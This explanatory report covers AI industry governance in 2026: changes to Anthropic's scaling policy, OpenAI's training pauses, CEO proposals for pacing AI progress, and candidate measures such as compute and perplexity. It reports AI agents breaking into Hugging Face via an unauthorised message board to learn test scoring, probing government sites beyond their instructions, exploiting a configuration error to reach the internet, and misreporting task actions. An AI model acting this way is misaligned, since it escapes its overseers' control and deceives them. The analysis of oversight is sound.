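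Version 3.1 also redefines the threshold for automated research. Under the February definition, a model would have crossed it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Since April, the threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

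Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding test than it sounds, because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less.

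Anthropic described these changes as mostly clarifications. By METR's count it has issued three more versions since.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast.

Anthropic's other reasons came from experience. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether one had. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not show whether they had reached the threshold. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty was enough to justify precautions inside the company, but it was a weak argument for action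 by anyone else.

Some of the higher requirements also looked impossible for a single company to meet. RAND had described its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

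Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but write in their own names, were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more favorable. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In their view, if the company had kept the promise to pause and later used the exit clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do.

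Their approval is conditional. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also think that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that it should be pushing harder for regulation if that is the only solution to the problem it describes.

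### Was it ever a commitment?

Mowshowitz agrees that openly abandoning the promise was better than quietly breaking it later, but he faults Anthropic for having let people rely on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but still wants the company held to account. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, added that Anthropic had used the promise to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

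The company's staff defended it in different ways. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that it had made "any kind of U-turn". Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and had never claimed that they would not move. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text and many colleagues' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He also knew of discussions, open to staff, about a policy like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, so outsiders went on relying on the promise for a year while people inside the company were discussing its replacement.

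One defence of Anthropic is that its promise always had an exception, but this covered only cases where a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is now willing to cross the thresholds first. He is right about a close race, where the new position goes further than the old exception, but he overstates this a little because Appendix A still constrains the company when it has a clear lead.

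Nobody could have enforced the promise in court, so it could work only if breaking it would hurt Anthropic. It did work for a while, and Anthropic credits the policy with making it build the ASL-3 safeguards. But such a promise is only as strong as the rules for changing it. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. A duty can therefore disappear on the same day the public learns of the change. Anthropic had in effect promised only to follow its policy until it announced a different one, and there is no sign that it broke that promise in February. Its own employees, however, had described the policy as a promise to stop when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic dropped that promise once it expected the expense.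 A notice period of several months would have made the promise stronger, as would a rule that changes do not apply to models already in training.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that its research agents had less protection than its customers' agents.

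OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI described a narrower measure, saying it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

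OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the 7 August post on Astra's possible Critical rating, announced a pause in all internal work with the model that did not yet meet the company's new security controls. Much of that work was still on hold eleven days later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

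Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. OpenAI was stricter than the framework's wording in acting before it was sure of Astra's rating, but less strict in letting Astra work continue if it met the new controls. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in its post of 1 September that it had paused the training after the break-in to harden its systems. That earlier pause was not based on the framework's thresholds, because OpenAI had not yet identified Astra as possibly Critical when the pause began.

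Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called it its "most aligned model to date". In one of OpenAI's tests, the previous model had tried to attack forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate how often it would do this elsewhere. The conflict between the two results still matters because OpenAI relied heavily on its own tests when it decided to release the model.

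### The autumn pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces the pause more directly to a research model that used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening the isolation of its research systems, so the summer's repairs had not been enough.

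OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The pause lasted four weeks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October the company restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training.

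Three days into that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These tested whether the model stays within its authorised scope and how it reports what it did during a task, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

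The decision had a commercial downside for OpenAI. Jackson notes that it came just before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make such a decision alone, because the next one may go the other way.

The framework's part in these decisions varied:

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What the framework required |
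|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in | No explicit duty |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, for a period that varied by task | A halt if the model was Critical, until OpenAI had specified safeguards |
| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Training and internal use of the most advanced models | Four weeks, to 23 October | Adequate safeguards during development, if the models were Critical |
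| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Adequate protection against a misaligned model, with no set score |

OpenAI was more careful than its Preparedness Framework required in July and probably in September. The framework sets a minimum, so management was free to do more. In August the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

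The framework sets no score for alignment, which also makes the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra hard to use as evidence about the framework. OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the failings, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted that month in *AI #195*. Nobody can tell from the framework whether the new model had improved enough to meet the standard OpenAI applied in September or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

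## What have the heads of AI companies proposed?

In 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies asked governments for little more than disclosure rules. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for binding tests. In September he called for slower progress, and the leaders of three rival companies publicly agreed. The proposals at first covered what a company publishes, then what it releases, and finally what it trains and how it uses its models in its own research.

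### From disclosure to binding tests

Anthropic made the clearest request of 2025 when it proposed in July that the largest developers be required to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, and that lying about their compliance be illegal. This would have made the voluntary frameworks mandatory by law, but each company would still have written its own.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he had asked for so little regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Disclosure would at least produce evidence for a better law, so Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei conceded that these laws were "not enough" but wrote that they had "felt like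 all that was possible".

On a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, both favored slower AI development, but neither offered to slow his own company. Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement to slow down with rival countries building the same technology, and he argued for refusing to sell them advanced chips.

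By June, Amodei thought the evidence now existed, pointing mainly to Claude Mythos and its hacking skills. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

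Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would publish regular risk reports, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of them. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic accepted that Congress might override state laws on these risks, but only with a federal law at least as strong as its proposal.

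This went well beyond disclosure because someone other than the company could refuse permission. But Amodei wrote about blocking a model's release, not its training, so a company with a model that was very good at AI research could have kept it in-house and used it to build the next one. He added that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

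#### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published their own plans within about five weeks of Amodei's, and Axios compared the three. Hassabis modelled his on FINRA, the authority that American brokerage firms fund and the federal government oversees. The AI industry would likewise pay for a standards body under federal supervision. Submitting models for review before release would be voluntary at first, but could later become a condition for selling in the American market.

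Altman preferred the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. He proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply would risk losing access to frontier models and markets.

The plans differ mainly in who makes the final decision on releasing a model. Amodei wanted a government able to block releases from the first day, while Hassabis would start with a body that could only advise. Hassabis's plan is easier to set up because it can start before Congress acts. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". But praising a scheme that starts out voluntary commits a company to little. None of the three plans limited how fast models could improve, so a company whose model passed its tests could follow it with a much stronger one as soon as that was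 trained.

### The staff statement of July

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement by employees of the leading laboratories, addressed that omission. It argues that society may need to buy time, because AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. But it says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to deliberately slow frontier development as a whole.

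The signatories ask only that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They don't say how fast progress should be, when to use the tools or who would decide, and they ask nothing of their own employers. Someone who thought AI was advancing at the right speed could have signed as a precaution.

This is probably why the statement attracted so many senior people. The site listed 1,171 signatories at the end of July, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Amodei was the only chief executive among the twenty names displayed first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

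Some signatories wrote in personal comments that they wanted more. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that the laboratories would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". These comments are evidence of what those individuals believed, but the other signatories did not sign them.

All the frontier companies then settled on the word "pacing", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI had just paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused training in some environments after Claude took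 unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which its models train.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went beyond the staff statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time to slow down had come. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to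 it.

Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would "still seem fast". He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, regardless of what its competitors did, and called on governments to require it of the other companies.

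The second proposal is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

The third is global coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

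Only the second and third steps would directly slow AI development. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company keeps a promise about pace, but a company could also admit them without slowing down. So on the day Amodei called for slower progress, he committed Anthropic to closer scrutiny but left its pace to be agreed later.

Amodei also set a limit on the second step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Yet in September he had written that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By his own figures, coordination among democracies would usually provide less time than he hoped for.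 The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow China down, such as controls on chip exports.

#### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

The responses came within nine hours. Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right." His company, SpaceXAI, had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed working through.

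Berkowitz reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development. This fairly summarizes the mood but overstates what Altman, Musk and Hassabis wrote. Altman agreed with the aim but mentioned none of the steps. Musk's three words could refer to the whole plan or just to the passage he quoted. Hassabis came closest to endorsing the plan itself but kept his reservations about the details. Google's support consisted of his post. None of the three matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators that day, and none gave a speed or a date. Berkowitz added that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what oversight and "slow" meant.

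That day, Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. Later in September, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI each published a new text on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his September plan into an outline for a federal law, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the first four of its five principles at length, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises all five:

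1. Companies must assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government may block a model's release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
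3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company must wait before using it to improve the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. A company may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The second principle closes the gap in the June proposal, because a company could no longer avoid the government's veto by keeping a dangerous model to itself. The third makes Anthropic's voluntary step mandatory for everyone. The fourth is new and targets what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He points out that companies have long used AI for small parts of the work, such as writing code that filters data,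 so a ban on all AI assistance would make little sense. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between that kind of assistance and full self-improvement.

The fifth principle would turn the if-then commitment into law. It closely resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also bind competitors, which addresses Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise, and the government could enforce it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. He was open to either approach but preferred to make training and deployment wait for safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. New legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for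 Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

Amodei also took a firmer position on state laws than Anthropic had in June. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying a federal law should be "primarily" a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that comply with the law would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

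He still rejected a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes powerful AI can be built safely, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

#### What Anthropic had delayed

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay. In it, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. He wrote that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay, and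 that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

News reports often conflated the six-week delay with a separate measure, Anthropic's earlier pause on the general release of new frontier models. That pause applies to models Anthropic has already trained and lasts until the classifiers that block misuse are good enough, whereas the six-week delay applies to a model it has not begun to pretrain. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

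Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial commercial sacrifice, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The delay seems to do little to slow AI development. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project models the speed of AI progress, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

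Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training as usual. Another replied that a false public claim would be an outrageous risk because someone inside the company would expose it. That is somewhat reassuring, but embedded evaluators could answer the question directly. Anthropic had begun working with three such organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

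Anthropic's transfer of staff may matter more. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than a hundred others, including several senior leaders. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

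Anthropic also began a trial of the fourth principle. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. The trial began weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. He described these voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise.

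### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the other text, *People must remain in control of the future*, together with the company. They start from the claim that AI should increase people's power over their lives, and argue that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

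*People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary with the same title. First, there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Second, moving past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

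Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a common yardstick for setting the thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this the week before and published the company's own scores. The first threshold would depend on whether humans can still monitor the models' behaviour. OpenAI wants the laboratories to follow the same rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind, and says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

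The text does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes concludes that OpenAI is really saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that rises only after a company has demonstrated its safeguards would still stop a company that couldn't do so. But it is a reasonable reading of the current proposal, since any company could claim to comply without a specified limit or anyone named to check it.

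#### Where the two texts differ

OpenAI's second principle and Amodei's fifth are nearly the same. Both OpenAI and Amodei assume that development will continue, and both would make further progress depend on safeguards. OpenAI would also limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and let society decide how large that gap should become, a concern largely missing from Amodei's list. Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly one generation of models can help build the next, but over enough generations it would permit any level of capability.

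They also expect different people to act. Amodei addresses Congress and wants an agency with the power to block training, while OpenAI mainly addresses other laboratories. His proposal is easier to check because anyone can see whether a law with a 60-day wait has passed. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and calls this a commitment every laboratory should be willing to make. The commitment has no measurable condition, so nobody could establish that OpenAI had broken it until it was too late to matter.

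Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI published nothing comparable that day. On 29 November, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models. Eleven weeks before that, Hassabis had agreed with an essay that listed self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

The companies' positions by the end of November were these:

| Company | Done | Promised | Asked of others |
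|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paused some training after incidents in the summer; admitted embedded evaluators; delayed its next pretraining run; paused general release of new frontier models; moved staff to safety work | Continuing access for evaluators; a longer delay if safety and security are not good enough in January; a 14-day wait before new models do capabilities research, as an experiment | A federal law with five principles; coordination among democracies; an attempt at agreement with China |
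| OpenAI | Paused some training in the summer and again for four weeks in the autumn; cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra; published its perplexity scores | Never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control, with no test attached | Shared limits that rise as companies demonstrate safeguards; international standards |
| Google DeepMind | No slowdown announced with Hassabis's endorsement | Nothing beyond its existing framework | A standards body, with reviews that are voluntary at first |
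| SpaceXAI | No slowdown announced with Musk's endorsement | Nothing specific | Nothing beyond Musk's agreement with Amodei |

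## How could the pace of development be measured and limited?

OpenAI wants limits that rise as safeguards improve, and Amodei wants companies to wait before a new model helps to build the next one. Either rule needs a measure that is available early enough for a company to stop and is hard for the company to distort. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the pretraining loss, a capabilities index, the share of AI research that AI does, and the time between successive models.

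### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A developer can estimate it before training begins by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the frontier models their laws cover.

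Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI. By early 2025, companies were already turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published much stronger evidence that the threshold is a poor guide. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. Kaplan said that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability, and he thought that a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without ever using more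 than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

A company can legitimately get under a compute limit by improving its methods. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more models, but only for a time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A company could also move work out of the training run that counts toward the limit, for instance by generating training data on other computers.

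Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to test ideas. This suggests limiting the total compute used for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that an auditor verify the figures, and that no more than 15 per cent of the compute go to research on making models more capable. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway progress driven by AI) by roughly a year.

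A simple formula from Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough estimate of this effect. The formula treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Larsen and Dean illustrate their scheme with an imaginary company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. If the company cut that share to 15 per cent and its labour stayed the same, the formula implies that progress would fall to about 52 per cent of its former speed. Progress falls by less than compute does because researchers can partly make up for the loss, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully.

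The easiest way to evade this cap is to relabel the work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research, product development or capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. A cap that covered everything a company does would be impossible to evade, but it would leave companies no spare compute for safety.

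### Pretraining loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is low if the model tends to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on, the loss is

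L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity is e^L. Since each determines the other, people often use the two terms interchangeably, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.625. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 0.470. Their average is 0.693, so the perplexity is e^0.693, or 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

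The example also shows why two companies' losses are hard to compare. Suppose another company's model divides the same text into eight tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 1 in 16. The total is still 2.773, but the average is 0.347 and the perplexity 1.41. The second model looks much better, although it predicted the text equally well. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem if every company used the same test text.

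#### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should compare their progress at prediction. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where the company stood.

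The loss has several advantages as a limit. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached the top score on ordinary benchmarks. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning (RL), the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. The company could therefore stop before the model learned to use its abilities, including ones nobody had thought to test for, in dangerous ways.

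Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He did not set the first limit, but he expected further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, which is a perplexity of roughly 2.

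OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that they had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. If the recent rate holds, the company will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. The limit would have to be ready early in 2027 to apply before then.

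The recent acceleration may be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, but doubts it himself. He also reports that OpenAI acknowledged its test sample was small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens.

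*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Different laboratories' scores are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, the measure misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen and colleagues consider the first fairly easy to solve, since a third party could build a shared test set. They are not very worried about the second and fourth, because these only make it hard to decide when to slow down, and they think it is already time to do so.

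They are more concerned that companies could game the test. In their example, a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the test includes even one such token, although the model may be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

Overconfidence is a subtler way to raise the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. For example, on a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.999 has a loss of 0.69, because each confident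 mistake adds so much to the loss. A rule against models with a loss below 0.60 would stop the first model and allow the more accurate one.

### A capabilities index

A capabilities index measures what a finished model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models get almost every question wrong and later models get almost every question right. The method therefore combines scores from many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

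Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A simple speed limit would cap that rise at, for example, seven points a year, but the scores aren't precise enough to enforce a cap closely. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

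The same model scores 169.9 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, more than seven points higher. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration, which may explain part of the difference. A limit would need one set of tests and one way of running them. Otherwise, companies could honestly disagree about half a year's progress.

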